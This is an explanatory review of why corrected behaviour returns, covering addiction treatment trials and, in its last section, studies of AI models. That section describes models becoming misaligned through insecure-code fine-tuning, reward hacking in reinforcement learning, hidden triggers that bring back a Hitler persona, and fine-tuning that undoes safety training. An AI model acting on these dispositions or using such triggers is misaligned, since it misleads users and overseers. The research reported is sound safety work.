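Looking at beer also does not extinguish the learned response to drinking it. If a first beer acts as a signal for a second, a drinker may need practice at stopping after one. Participants in Dawe's and Kavanagh's trials got this practice because their sessions included a dose of alcohol, but they did no better than the comparison groups. This is weak evidence against the idea, because neither trial compared exposure with and without the drink. A trial that did so should measure how much people drink once they have lapsed.

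McClernon and colleagues tried something similar with 20 smokers, who smoked reduced-nicotine cigarettes for four weeks while wearing nicotine patches to ease withdrawal. Afterwards, the smokers' amygdala, a brain region involved in conditioning, responded less to smoking pictures, and four people stayed abstinent for four weeks. The study had no control group, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the treatment caused these results.

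Other researchers have tried to strengthen extinction. Santa Ana and colleagues gave smokers either a placebo or D-cycloserine, a drug that helps people lose fears during exposure, before two long exposure sessions. A week later, breath tests suggested that the D-cycloserine group had smoked less, but the difference was gone by week four. In *Exposure to Olfactory Alcohol Cues During Non-rapid Eye Movement Sleep* (2022), Zhu, Ni and colleagues exposed sleeping patients to the smell of alcohol, but this did not reduce craving.

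### Less craving without less drug use

All these repairs assume that weaker responses to cues will lead to less drug use. But craving predicts use only modestly, and trial results also cast doubt on this assumption. In two of Mellentin's trials, cue exposure with coping skills reduced drinking but did not reduce cue-triggered craving more than the comparison treatment did. Drummond and Glautier found that patients' craving before treatment did not predict their later drinking. In Marissen's trial, cue exposure reduced skin responses to heroin cues more than placebo therapy did, but more of the patients who received it relapsed.

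A fall in craving during treatment may not be due to extinction. In *The efficacy of cue exposure with response prevention* (2007), Havermans and colleagues compared cue exposure with relaxation in 70 inpatients who used various drugs, and urges fell in both groups. Patients may have become used to the test or benefited from the rest of their treatment. *Cue-exposure to alcohol-associated stimuli reduces autonomic reactivity, but not craving and anxiety* reports weaker bodily responses but no similar fall in craving. A clinic that measured only one kind of response could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about whether extinction had occurred.

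Marissen's trial can't show whether reducing craving prevents relapse, because craving fell by about the same amount in both groups. A test would need a version of cue exposure that reduces craving more than the comparison treatment does. Researchers could measure craving through phone reports from patients' daily lives, then follow their drug use for at least six months. If craving fell but drug use didn't, then reducing craving would not prevent relapse, or would at least matter much less than the rationale for cue exposure implies.

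### Recalling the memory before extinction

Ordinary extinction leaves much of the old learning in place, so some researchers have tried to change the old memory itself. According to reconsolidation theory, recalling a memory makes it unstable for up to about six hours before it settles again. Extinction during that period might alter the original memory instead of adding a competing one. If so, the response should be less likely to return with time or in a new setting.

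Xue and colleagues reported in 2012 that recalling drug-related memories shortly before extinction reduced drug seeking in animals and craving in people addicted to heroin. Researchers have since tried similar methods with other drugs. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Post‐Retrieval Strategies to Reduce Drug Craving in Methamphetamine Use Disorders*, cite a study by Germeroth and colleagues in which smokers craved less and smoked less each day. The drop in smoking is more useful evidence than the drop in craving, though it does not show that the smokers stayed abstinent.

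Li and colleagues tested the method with 46 people in a compulsory rehabilitation centre in China, nearly all of whom had used methamphetamine. On two consecutive days, everyone watched a five-minute drug video to bring back the memory. After a ten-minute rest, one group did nothing more, another had 30 minutes of extinction with drug pictures, videos and models, and a third played Tetris for 30 minutes. Tetris uses visual imagination, which might interfere with the memory as it is stored again.

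On the day after treatment, the groups did not differ significantly in craving, and the extinction group had the strongest skin responses to drug pictures. A month later, the extinction group reported less craving than the group that had only watched the video before they saw any drug cues, but the two groups did not differ after drug videos. The published p-value for the difference before the cues, 0.048, matches a one-sided test with 13 people in each group. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.10.

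Li and colleagues also report a much larger effect when they combine the three test days, and conclude that both extinction and Tetris reduced craving. But the statistics for this analysis correspond to nine values per group, and only four people from the Tetris group took the last test. Three test days with three craving ratings each would give nine averages, so the analysis seems to have treated averages as separate people, which would make the effect look far more certain than it was.

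The study also had no group that received extinction without first recalling the memory, so it can't show whether the recall made any difference. The researchers couldn't measure relapse either, because nobody in the centre could get methamphetamine. A stronger trial would give everyone the same extinction sessions, randomly assign some people to watch the drug video first, and test for drug use in the months after they go home.

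## Opioid maintenance compared with detoxification

For decades, American doctors treated opioid addiction by getting patients off the drug in hospital and then trying to teach them to live without it. The federal hospital at Lexington, Kentucky, which opened in 1935, was the best known for this. Hunt and Odoroff (1962), in *Followup Study of Narcotic Drug Addicts After Hospitalization*, followed up patients who then went home to New York City.

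Their team made some contact with 1,881 of the 1,912 patients discharged between July 1952 and December 1955. At first they counted a single injection of heroin as readdiction, because they assumed that anyone who used once would soon be addicted again. But some patients injected once or twice and then stopped, so the team changed the definition to at least one injection a day for two weeks, which is much closer to a relapse than to a lapse.

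By the end of 1956, 90.1% of the patients had become readdicted, 6.6% were abstinent, and the rest used irregularly or were hard to classify. Within six months, 83.3% of all patients had become readdicted. But the team stopped following patients once they were readdicted, so the 90.1% includes anyone who later quit. *A Twelve-Year Follow-up of New York Narcotic Addicts* reports that 90% of Vaillant's 100 Lexington patients also relapsed after leaving.

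Longer hospital stays made little difference to relapse. Among voluntary patients under 30, about 96% of those who left within a month became readdicted, compared with 91% of those who stayed longer. Time in hospital beyond the first month had no clear benefit. Because these patients chose when to leave, even the small difference may reflect who stayed rather than the effect of a longer stay.

### Detoxification, maintenance and blockade

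Lexington offered detoxification, which means taking a patient off opioids over days or weeks, usually with medicine to ease withdrawal. In maintenance, the patient takes a steady dose of methadone or buprenorphine, with no set end date. A taper gradually reduces the dose of such a medicine to zero, either as part of detoxification or after years of maintenance. Blockade uses naltrexone, which stops opioids from working.

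| Treatment | Physically dependent on opioids? | Effect of heroin |
|---|---|---|
| Completed detoxification | No | Strong, because tolerance has fallen |
| Maintenance | Yes | Weak |
| Blockade with naltrexone | No | Little or none until the naltrexone wears off |

Heroin activates opioid receptors, proteins on nerve cells that normally respond to the body's own painkilling chemicals. The cells adjust to daily use, so the user develops tolerance and falls ill when the drug wears off. Heroin is short-acting, so a dependent person typically takes it three or four times a day.

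Methadone activates the same receptors as heroin, but Mattick, Breen and colleagues (2009) explain in *Methadone maintenance therapy versus no opioid replacement therapy for opioid dependence* that one dose works for about 24 hours. Suppose the body clears half of its methadone each day. A patient who takes 60 mg every morning will eventually have about 120 mg in the body just after a dose and 60 mg just before the next. The level never falls far enough to cause withdrawal. The patient's cells have also adjusted to this much opioid, so heroin taken on top of it has little effect.

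Buprenorphine is a partial agonist, so it activates opioid receptors only partly, even at high doses. Partial activation is usually enough to prevent withdrawal, and it limits the effect on breathing, which makes a fatal overdose less likely. Buprenorphine also binds tightly to the receptors, so heroin can't easily displace it. Naltrexone binds to the receptors without activating them. It causes severe withdrawal in anyone who still has opioids in the body, so patients have to complete detoxification before they start it.

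A patient on methadone is still physically dependent on an opioid, but physical dependence is not the same as addiction. DSM-5 doesn't count tolerance or withdrawal towards a diagnosis of opioid use disorder when someone takes an opioid as prescribed. Someone who needs methadone every morning but no longer uses heroin can therefore be in remission.

### The first trials of methadone

Vincent Dole and Marie Nyswander introduced methadone maintenance in New York in the 1960s. *Globally Informed, Locally Responsive* (Newman, 2017) describes their 1965 report on 22 long-term heroin users, who did very well on methadone in a research unit. Dole and Nyswander then had similar results with 750 patients outside the unit, but they had no comparison group, so they could not show how these patients would have done without methadone.

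In 1969, Dole and colleagues reported a small trial in which heroin users in a New York jail were chosen by lottery to start methadone ten days before release. Over the next 50 weeks, two of the 12 men given methadone reported using heroin, compared with all 15 men on a waiting list.

Newman and Whitehill published a stricter test in 1979. They recruited 100 men in Hong Kong who had been dependent on heroin for at least four years and had already tried treatment. All of them spent two weeks in hospital on 60 mg of methadone a day. Half then stayed on methadone, at an average of 97 mg a day. The others had their dose reduced by 1 mg a day for 60 days and then received a placebo. Neither the patients nor the clinic staff knew who was in which group, though many of the men on placebo probably guessed.

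Most of the men on methadone stayed in treatment, and most of the others left. Later trials had similar results:

| Trial | Comparison treatment | Still in treatment: maintenance | Still in treatment: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1979 (methadone) | 60-day taper, then placebo | 76% | 10% |
| Bangkok, 1991 (methadone) | 45-day taper | 76% | 34% |
| United States, 2000 (methadone) | Four months of methadone, then a 60-day taper | 86% | 20% |
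| Sweden, 2003 (buprenorphine) | 6-day taper, then placebo | 75% | 0% |
| United States, 2008 (methadone) | 21-day taper | 64% | 10% |

These differences exaggerate the benefit of maintenance, because patients have less reason to attend a clinic that no longer gives them an effective medicine. Drug tests are a better measure, and they show that methadone clearly reduced heroin use but did not eliminate it. Across six trials that Mattick and colleagues combined, 46% of people assigned to methadone tested positive for heroin at follow-up, compared with 67% of people in the comparison groups.

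More counselling did not make up for the loss of methadone. In the American trial from 2000, patients in the taper group received more therapy than the maintenance group, and the clinic offered them months of aftercare. The patients who stayed on methadone still used less heroin and took fewer risks such as sharing needles. The researchers had hoped to find an equally effective alternative to maintenance (UCSF, 2000).

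### Buprenorphine, and what happens after the taper

*1-year retention and social function after buprenorphine-assisted relapse prevention treatment* (Kakko and colleagues, 2003) reports a Swedish trial of 40 people who did not qualify for methadone under Sweden's strict rules. They received either buprenorphine for a year or a six-day taper followed by a placebo. Everyone also had weekly counselling and relapse-prevention group therapy, but no placebo patient stayed in treatment for the year. Among the buprenorphine patients who stayed, about three-quarters of urine tests were negative for heroin and other illicit drugs.

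Some doctors thought people dependent on prescription painkillers might need shorter treatment than heroin users because they tend to have fewer other problems. Weiss, Potter and colleagues (2011), in *Adjunctive counseling during brief and extended buprenorphine-naloxone treatment for prescription opioid dependence*, tested this with 653 outpatients. All of them first took buprenorphine for two weeks and then tapered over another two. The tablets also contained naloxone, an opioid blocker added to discourage injection. Only 43 patients (6.6%) used few or no opioids through the taper and the following eight weeks.

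Of the others, 360 entered a second phase, with 12 weeks of buprenorphine, a four-week taper and another eight weeks of follow-up:

| When researchers measured success | Patients who succeeded |
|---|---|
| End of 12 weeks on buprenorphine | 177 of 360 (49.2%) |
| Eight weeks after the taper | 31 of 360 (8.6%) |

Eight weeks after the taper, 31 patients were doing well, so at least 146 of the 177 who had done well on buprenorphine no longer were. Weiss and Rao (2017) explain in *The Prescription Opioid Addiction Treatment Study* that a missing urine sample counted as positive. This rule may have made the drop look larger, because patients had more reason to turn up while they were collecting a prescription, but it probably can't explain most of the drop.

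Adding individual drug counselling to regular doctor visits made no difference to the overall results. It may have helped patients who had used heroin and attended most of their sessions, but that result comes from only 70 people. In *Buprenorphine-Naloxone Works for Prescription Opioid Dependence As Long As It Is Maintained*, Friedmann suggests that doctors say "counseling-assisted pharmacotherapy" instead of "medication-assisted treatment", because the medicine provides most of the benefit.

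Earlier American trials made short tapers look better by measuring outcomes too early. *Prior National Drug Abuse Treatment Clinical Trials Network (CTN) opioid use disorder trials* describes two that compared a 13-day buprenorphine taper with clonidine. Patients counted as successes if they completed the taper and had a negative urine test on day 13. Buprenorphine did much better, but a patient who relapsed on day 14 would still have counted as a success.

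Naltrexone is an alternative for patients who don't want to take an opioid. PsychiatryOnline's *Buprenorphine Bests Naltrexone in Treating Heroin Addicts* (2008) describes a Malaysian trial with 126 heroin users who had just completed two weeks of residential detoxification. They received buprenorphine, naltrexone or a placebo, with counselling, for 24 weeks. Buprenorphine was better than the other two at keeping people in treatment and abstinent, according to HealthDay. aidsmap's *Opiate-substitution therapy quadruples treatment success in Malaysian heroin users* reports that patients on buprenorphine stayed off heroin about three times as long as those on placebo. Patients can stop taking naltrexone without withdrawal symptoms, so it is easy to give up. Monthly injections prevent missed tablets, but the patient still has to return for each one.

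### Deaths during and after treatment

Randomised trials say surprisingly little about whether maintenance saves lives. Mattick and colleagues found four methadone trials that reported deaths:

| Trial | Deaths: methadone | Deaths: comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1979 | 3 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Sweden, 1981 | 0 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| United States, 1991 | 0 of 149 | 2 of 152 |
| United States, 2007 | 0 of 71 | 1 of 70 |
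| Total | 3 of 287 | 8 of 289 |

The combined estimate is that methadone halved the risk of death, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 90% reduction to more than a doubling. The trials were far too small to show whether methadone reduces deaths. Researchers would need about 2,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17 deaths per 1,000 people to eight.

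The Swedish buprenorphine trial had a similar result. BioWorld reported that nobody on buprenorphine died, compared with 25% of the placebo group, which would be five people if the groups were equal. The trial had so few patients that one fewer death would weaken the evidence considerably. By Fisher's exact test, five deaths to none would arise by chance about 5% of the time, and four to none about 11% of the time.

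Most of the evidence on deaths therefore comes from studies that follow patients in ordinary care. Mattick and colleagues cite two such studies from 2008 that found lower death rates in people receiving maintenance. These studies can exaggerate the benefit, because patients who return to heavy heroin use may drop out of treatment, and their deaths then count as deaths outside treatment.

There is good reason to expect more deaths after people leave maintenance treatment, because their tolerance to opioids falls. Methadone keeps tolerance high in a man who used to inject a whole bag of heroin at a time. A few weeks after a taper, the same bag may stop his breathing, especially if he uses it somewhere unfamiliar. Detoxification in hospital carries the same danger, as does naltrexone once it wears off. A taper can therefore do serious harm even if it goes smoothly and the patient lapses only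 once.

Maintenance has risks too. Methadone can kill in overdose, which is why clinics often supervise each dose.

### Does relapse after a taper show that the medicine was working?

Dole and Nyswander believed that long-term heroin use permanently damages the body's metabolism and that regular doses of an opioid correct the damage. On this view, patients relapse after a taper because they still need the medicine, much as blood pressure may rise again when someone stops taking blood pressure tablets.

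Withdrawal is another possible explanation for the same relapses. Methadone keeps patients physically dependent on opioids, so stopping it causes withdrawal and craving, which could drive them back to heroin. If so, maintenance prolongs part of the problem it seems to control. The trials in Hong Kong and Sweden can't settle this, because patients in the comparison groups were coming off an opioid.

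People who never had maintenance are more informative. Hunt and Odoroff cite research showing that signs of withdrawal disappear within two weeks, but that the body usually takes at least 120 days to readjust fully. About 90% of the voluntary Lexington patients who stayed more than 120 days became readdicted. They had no maintenance medicine to come off and little or no withdrawal left to escape, yet they relapsed about as often as the others.

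Two trials with people who had already stopped using heroin are better evidence, because participants were assigned to treatment at random. In the Malaysian trial, everyone had completed detoxification before the first dose, and buprenorphine still prevented or delayed many relapses. In the 2007 American trial, prisoners with a history of heroin dependence received counselling, either alone or with methadone that continued after their release. A month after release, 27% of those assigned to methadone tested positive for heroin, compared with 63% of those who had counselling alone. The prisoners who had counselling alone were not coming off a maintenance dose, so going without methadone could not have caused withdrawal.

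Maintenance therefore does more than prevent the withdrawal that stopping it would cause. Dole and Nyswander may still have been wrong about permanent damage, though. A patient who goes back to the same dealers and empty evenings may relapse for reasons that have little to do with metabolism. Most of the soldiers who became addicted in Vietnam also recovered without maintenance, which is hard to explain if addiction always leaves a lasting need for opioids.

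It is less clear whether months of maintenance make it easier or harder to stop opioids later. In the trial of prescription opioid users, the success rate was 6.6% after a few weeks of buprenorphine and 8.6% after a few months. Everyone in the second group had already failed once, which might have made them less likely to succeed. But the two groups had different tapers and definitions of success.

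A better test would randomly assign people who had completed detoxification to either six months of buprenorphine followed by a slow taper, or no medicine. Researchers would compare the groups for a year after the taper. If buprenorphine only postpones relapse, the treated group's relapse rate should eventually match the untreated group's. If it gives people time to rebuild their lives, fewer of them should relapse in the end. If it deepens their dependence, they should end up worse off than people who never took it.

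### Patients who want to stop

Maintenance can be a burden even when it works. Patients in the Swedish trial had to take each dose under supervision for at least six months, which is hard to fit around a job or a family holiday. Long-acting buprenorphine injections remove the need for daily visits, but they don't help someone who wants to stop taking opioids altogether.

Other people's attitudes may also push patients to stop maintenance. Sharon Hall, a researcher in the 2000 American trial, told UCSF that people dislike methadone maintenance because it means continuing to provide an addictive drug. *Just call it "treatment"* describes traditionalists in the recovery movement who don't consider remission genuine if it depends on medication alone. A patient who hears this at a support group may taper without a medical reason, to win the group's approval.

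Some patients have no choice about leaving methadone treatment. Newman criticises programmes that press patients to come off methadone or discharge those who respond slowly. Hong Kong's clinics do neither, though Newman is not neutral about them, since he helped to run the 1979 trial there and advised the government. Discharging patients for still using heroin is especially hard to justify, because it removes a medicine that may be limiting how much they use.

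But the evidence doesn't support telling every patient to stay on medication for life. Weiss and Rao report that, three and a half years after the trial of prescription opioid users, patients on methadone or buprenorphine were more likely to be doing well, but a sizeable number were doing well without either. Although the researchers had lost touch with many participants, and those who managed without medication may have had milder problems to begin with, the results show that some people can stop.

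The tapers in these trials were also a poor model of how a careful doctor would help someone stop. They lasted between six and 60 days, and most followed a few weeks or months of treatment. The patients had agreed to join a study, and when they tapered depended on its schedule or on chance. The failure of these tapers is weak evidence about how a taper would go for a woman who has been stable on methadone for five years, has a job and a home, and wants to reduce her dose over the next 18 months.

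A supported taper would lower her dose in small steps and let her pause or go back up if craving or withdrawal returned. She and her doctor would also plan for a lapse, including the danger of going back to her old dose of heroin. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning patients who want to stop treatment to either a flexible or a fixed taper, and counting overdoses and deaths as well as heroin use. The American network that ran the earlier taper trials has designed a study, CTN-0100, on how long treatment should last and how patients should stop.

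How quickly a former patient can get back into treatment may matter as much as the speed of her taper. Hong Kong's clinics usually readmit former patients on the day they ask. In a city with a three-month waiting list, she would spend those months with easy access to heroin and much less tolerance than she used to have.

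## What brings corrected behaviour back in AI models

Developers of AI models also try to remove unwanted behaviour and then need to know whether it will return. Unlike doctors, they can make exact copies of a retrained model and test each copy in a different situation.

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a huge collection. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as helpful answers to questions. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

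Fine-tuning can change more than developers intend. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without mentioning them. The models then gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit to broad bad behaviour "emergent misalignment".

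A trained tendency is in a model's parameters, so it can appear in any conversation with any user. Researchers therefore have to test new conversations to find out whether retraining has corrected it. An instruction that a user has withdrawn works differently. Suppose a user asks a model to answer in rhyme, then tells it to stop, and five answers later it rhymes again. The request didn't change the model's parameters, but it is still in the text of the conversation, which the model processes for every answer. A new conversation would start without it.

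### Prompts that resemble the old training

Dubiński and colleagues trained bad behaviour into two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, by fine-tuning them on insecure code. They then tried to correct it by fine-tuning them on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations.

Researchers tested the models with eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do as ruler of the world. They collected 100 answers to each question from each of three training runs and had another AI model judge them. In some tests, they instructed the model to put its answer in a template in Python, a programming language. The questions still had nothing to do with code, but the format resembled the examples of insecure code.

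After fine-tuning on 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o appeared aligned on the standard questions, with 0.1% of its answers misaligned. In the code format, 0.41% were misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues describe this as ten times the standard rate, but the figures they give make it about four times. GPT-4o without this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers in the code format.

This comparison is based on very few answers. If the figures cover all three training runs, 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400, and a tenth of that is a single answer. The misaligned answers were also concentrated in two of the eight questions. But the researchers found the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, which they trained on up to about 43,000 good examples. They also found it when they used good examples from a different collection. Other reminders of code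 raised the rate too, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer.

The correction still mostly worked. In the earlier work, GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to ordinary prompts and 65% of the time to prompts that evoked code. The prompts weren't identical, but a fall to 0.41% is a large improvement. Whether the remaining misaligned answers matter depends on how people use the model. At that rate, a million requests of this kind would produce about 4,100 of them.

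The rates were far higher when the researchers mixed the good and bad examples in a single round of training:

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with a reminder of the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good examples | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good examples | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
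| 90% insecure code, 10% good examples | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good examples | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.3% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

Raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% made little difference to GPT-4o, so a fairly small share of bad data was enough. The mixed training shows how a bad disposition can escape standard tests. It is weaker evidence of how such a disposition returns after correction, because no one had tried to correct these models with further training.

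The reminder can also be a topic. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. GPT-4.1 was less selective and also gave some misaligned answers to questions that didn't mention fish or the sea.

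Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular settings, and that later good examples may correct the general tendencies more fully. The examples in the correction experiment were general conversations, so they probably gave the model little training in how to answer in a code template. This resembles renewal in animals, although the cause may differ. A useful test would be to correct one copy of the model with 10,000 general conversations and another with 10,000 good examples in code format. If the code examples removed the remaining misaligned answers, the problem would be a lack of such examples in the original correction, and developers who knew about the bad data could add them.

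### Triggers that are hard to guess

Developers who don't know about the bad data would have to guess which prompts to test, and the triggers can be surprising. Dubiński and colleagues found such triggers with inoculation prompting, a method of preventing emergent misalignment. The developer adds an instruction to the bad training examples, asking for the bad behaviour or making it seem acceptable, so that the model is less likely to behave badly without the instruction.

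The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be a malicious, evil assistant. That instruction reduced misalignment on the standard questions. But when they later told the model to be "maximally truth-seeking", a harmless instruction, it gave misaligned answers again. The truth-seeking instruction had no such effect on models fine-tuned on secure code.

The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. Every question about Hitler's life asked for the answer in an unusual format. The resulting models called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten called themselves Hitler in 1% of answers or fewer without the instruction, but the rate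 was close to 100% with it. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

These rates varied widely between training runs. A different inoculation prompt gave better results, with only the prompt itself and close paraphrases bringing the persona back. So there is no general rule for predicting which words will trigger it.

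The problem was smaller when the model wrote its own training examples and when the examples included written reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When they repeated the instruction in the test, 21.6% of answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned if another model had written the training examples, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the examples included written reasoning. The same examples with the reasoning removed gave a rate of 6.3%, so the reasoning explains only part of the fall.

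All of these experiments tested prevention, since the inoculation was part of the training that taught the bad behaviour. The results are a warning about how to test a model, but they don't show that correcting an existing disposition creates such unpredictable triggers.

### Correction after reinforcement learning

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic case at Anthropic. Dubiński and colleagues report that these models learned to "reward hack" through reinforcement learning on their own attempts, and that they also became misaligned more broadly. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task.

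MacDiarmid and colleagues then trained the models on human preferences between answers to chat-like prompts. After this training, the models showed no misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task in several steps. They called this "context-dependent misalignment".

This is much more than the 0.41% that remained in GPT-4o, and it appeared in the kind of work companies increasingly use these models for. The researchers deliberately set up training that would produce reward hacking, but they didn't give the models examples of the broader misbehaviour to copy, so the result is better evidence of what could happen by accident. It also suggests a remedy, which is to include agentic tasks in the corrective training as well as in the tests.

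### Harmless training that restores removed knowledge

A company may fine-tune a corrected model again for an unrelated reason, such as teaching it to answer customers' questions. Research on unlearning shows how this could undo an earlier correction. In unlearning, developers train a model to stop producing certain information, such as a person's private details. In benign relearning, this information comes back after training on harmless examples that don't contain it.

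Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, studied this with a version of Llama 2 that has seven billion parameters. The model had been through fine-tuning on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, so the knowledge was implanted. The researchers made it unlearn ten of the authors. They then trained it on one of two harmless sets and asked for the ten authors' full names:

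- Questions about the same ten authors, such as where one of them was born. These had a different form from the questions in the test, even though they included the authors' names.
- Questions that asked for the full names of other authors, in the same form as the questions in the test.

Training on the questions about other authors restored the missing names much better than training on the questions about the same authors. With one unlearning method, the first set restored the names after a few training steps while the second restored none, even though the names appeared only in the second set.

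Yoon and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing the names from the phrase that introduces them. The answers all began with similar words, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning made this phrase unlikely but suppressed the names much less. Training on other authors made the phrase likely again, and the missing names came back with it.

The researchers tested this explanation by rewording the questions in many ways before unlearning. The model then had to suppress the names themselves, and after 50 steps of unlearning, harmless training no longer brought them back. Earlier research suggested that a shared topic was the main cause of relearning, but some of its comparisons gave the more closely related examples more training steps.

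A disposition, such as a tendency to deceive users, differs from a fact about an author and may have no fixed phrase that training could restore. But Yoon and colleagues also tested safety-training methods that teach a model to refuse to answer, and found them far more vulnerable to relearning than the unlearning methods. A correction that mainly teaches a model to refuse may therefore be easy to undo by accident.

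### The pull of earlier training

In 2024, Ji and colleagues proposed that fine-tuned models tend to go back towards their pretrained state when further training disturbs them. They called this the rebound effect. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) extended the idea in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* with a mathematical account of why it happens, and tested it on three models with two to eight billion parameters.

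They measure alignment as the probability that a model gives an acceptable answer. During fine-tuning, the new examples push this probability in one direction, while a "rebound force" often pushes against a strong existing tendency. In the simplest version of their theory, for an answer of one word, the rebound force is

−p × A + (1 − p) × B

where p is the probability of an acceptable answer. A measures how concentrated the acceptable answers are, and B does the same for the unacceptable ones. Each is the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers within its group, so it is 1 if the model always gives the same answer and 0.1 if it chooses equally among ten.

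Suppose a model gives acceptable answers 90% of the time and divides the rest equally among ten unacceptable answers. If it always gives the same acceptable answer, the force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If it gives ten different acceptable answers equally often, the force is only −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. The theory therefore predicts that safety training with one stock refusal will be easier to reverse than training with varied answers.

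The experiments supported this prediction. Models that had learned safe behaviour from more uniform examples lost it faster, even when the researchers compared models at the same level of safety. This also happened when the later training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Huang and colleagues couldn't measure the force directly in models of this size, so another theory might explain the same results.

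The rebound can also help a developer. When the researchers induced emergent misalignment in models and then trained them on good answers, the misalignment fell sharply within a few steps. If a bad tendency came from fine-tuning, a return towards the pretrained state may remove it. The rebound is more dangerous when the tendency comes from pretraining and fine-tuning has only suppressed it.

Corrected models were quicker to learn the bad behaviour again. Huang and colleagues trained models on bad examples for different lengths of time to make them misaligned, reversed this with good examples, and then trained them on the bad examples once more. They started this last stage from versions whose measured misalignment was close to the original level. Models that had first been trained on the bad examples for longer became misaligned again faster, and a few training steps were enough to bring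 the behaviour back. The same happened with safe answers and with positive or negative film reviews, so the effect isn't specific to bad behaviour.

This kind of return requires someone to train the model on harmful examples again. It matters most for models that the public can download and fine-tune, because a developer can't control what happens to them after release.

### Has the behaviour gone, or has the model only stopped showing it?

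Fast relearning suggests that some of the old learning was still there. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined how long such learning lasts in small models with 12.6 million parameters. The researchers trained the models on an artificial language with grammar rules at four levels. At each level, a symbol could turn into any of six pairs of simpler symbols. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text that used only three of the six options.

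The models soon stopped using the deleted rules. To test whether the models could still interpret these rules, the researchers replaced part of a text with an equivalent part written with a deleted rule. If a model's internal activity stayed almost the same, the model was still treating the two versions as equivalent. This ability began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training than the models had needed to stop using the rules.

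Luo and colleagues explain the two speeds by how training moves the parameters. Let η be the size of each training step. If every step pushes a parameter in the same direction, the number of steps needed to move it a distance d is

t = d/η

If the steps go in random directions, they partly cancel out, and the number needed is roughly

t = (d/η)²

Halving the step size should double the time a steady change takes and quadruple the time a random one takes. In the experiments, the time until the models stopped using the deleted rules scaled as expected for a steady change, and the time until they lost the internal ability scaled as expected for a random one. This is good evidence that a steady change suppresses the behaviour while accumulated random changes slowly erase the ability behind it.

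The researchers then trained the models on the full grammar again. Soon after suppression, the models relearned the deleted rules at the upper three levels faster than a new model learned them. After very long fine-tuning, they relearned only the top-level rules faster. They never relearned the lowest-level rules faster, because a new model learns those almost immediately. This test used only one of the training runs.

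Relearning also began to slow before the internal ability faded, because continued fine-tuning made the deleted rules less and less likely. A behaviour that is slow to return may therefore be more deeply suppressed rather than erased.

A 34-million-parameter model of English and French gave similar results. When fine-tuned on English alone, it stopped producing French within 100 steps. If the researchers trained it on both languages again at that point, its French recovered almost at once. After 1,000 or more steps of English, relearning French took about as long as for a model that had learned only English. Coding models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters showed this two-speed pattern only in some cases.

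These models had learned the rules and languages in ordinary pretraining, and none of them had a bad disposition. Nobody has shown how many training steps it would take to erase a tendency to deceive from a model thousands of times larger. The number might be impractical, and training for that long could also damage abilities the developer wants to keep.

One of Luo's results seems to conflict with the code-format experiments. When the researchers gave a fine-tuned model the first half of a text that contained deleted rules, it used almost none of them in its continuation. This is probably because the original grammar chose each rule at random, so one deleted rule had never predicted others. Insecure code, by contrast, had always appeared in a coding context. A reminder may bring back old behaviour only if earlier training had linked the two.

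### Deadlines and threats of failure

Pressure might also bring back a corrected disposition, but none of these studies tested a corrected model with and without a deadline or a threat of failure. Testing only ordinary models couldn't settle the question, because pressure might make even a model that never had the disposition cut corners.

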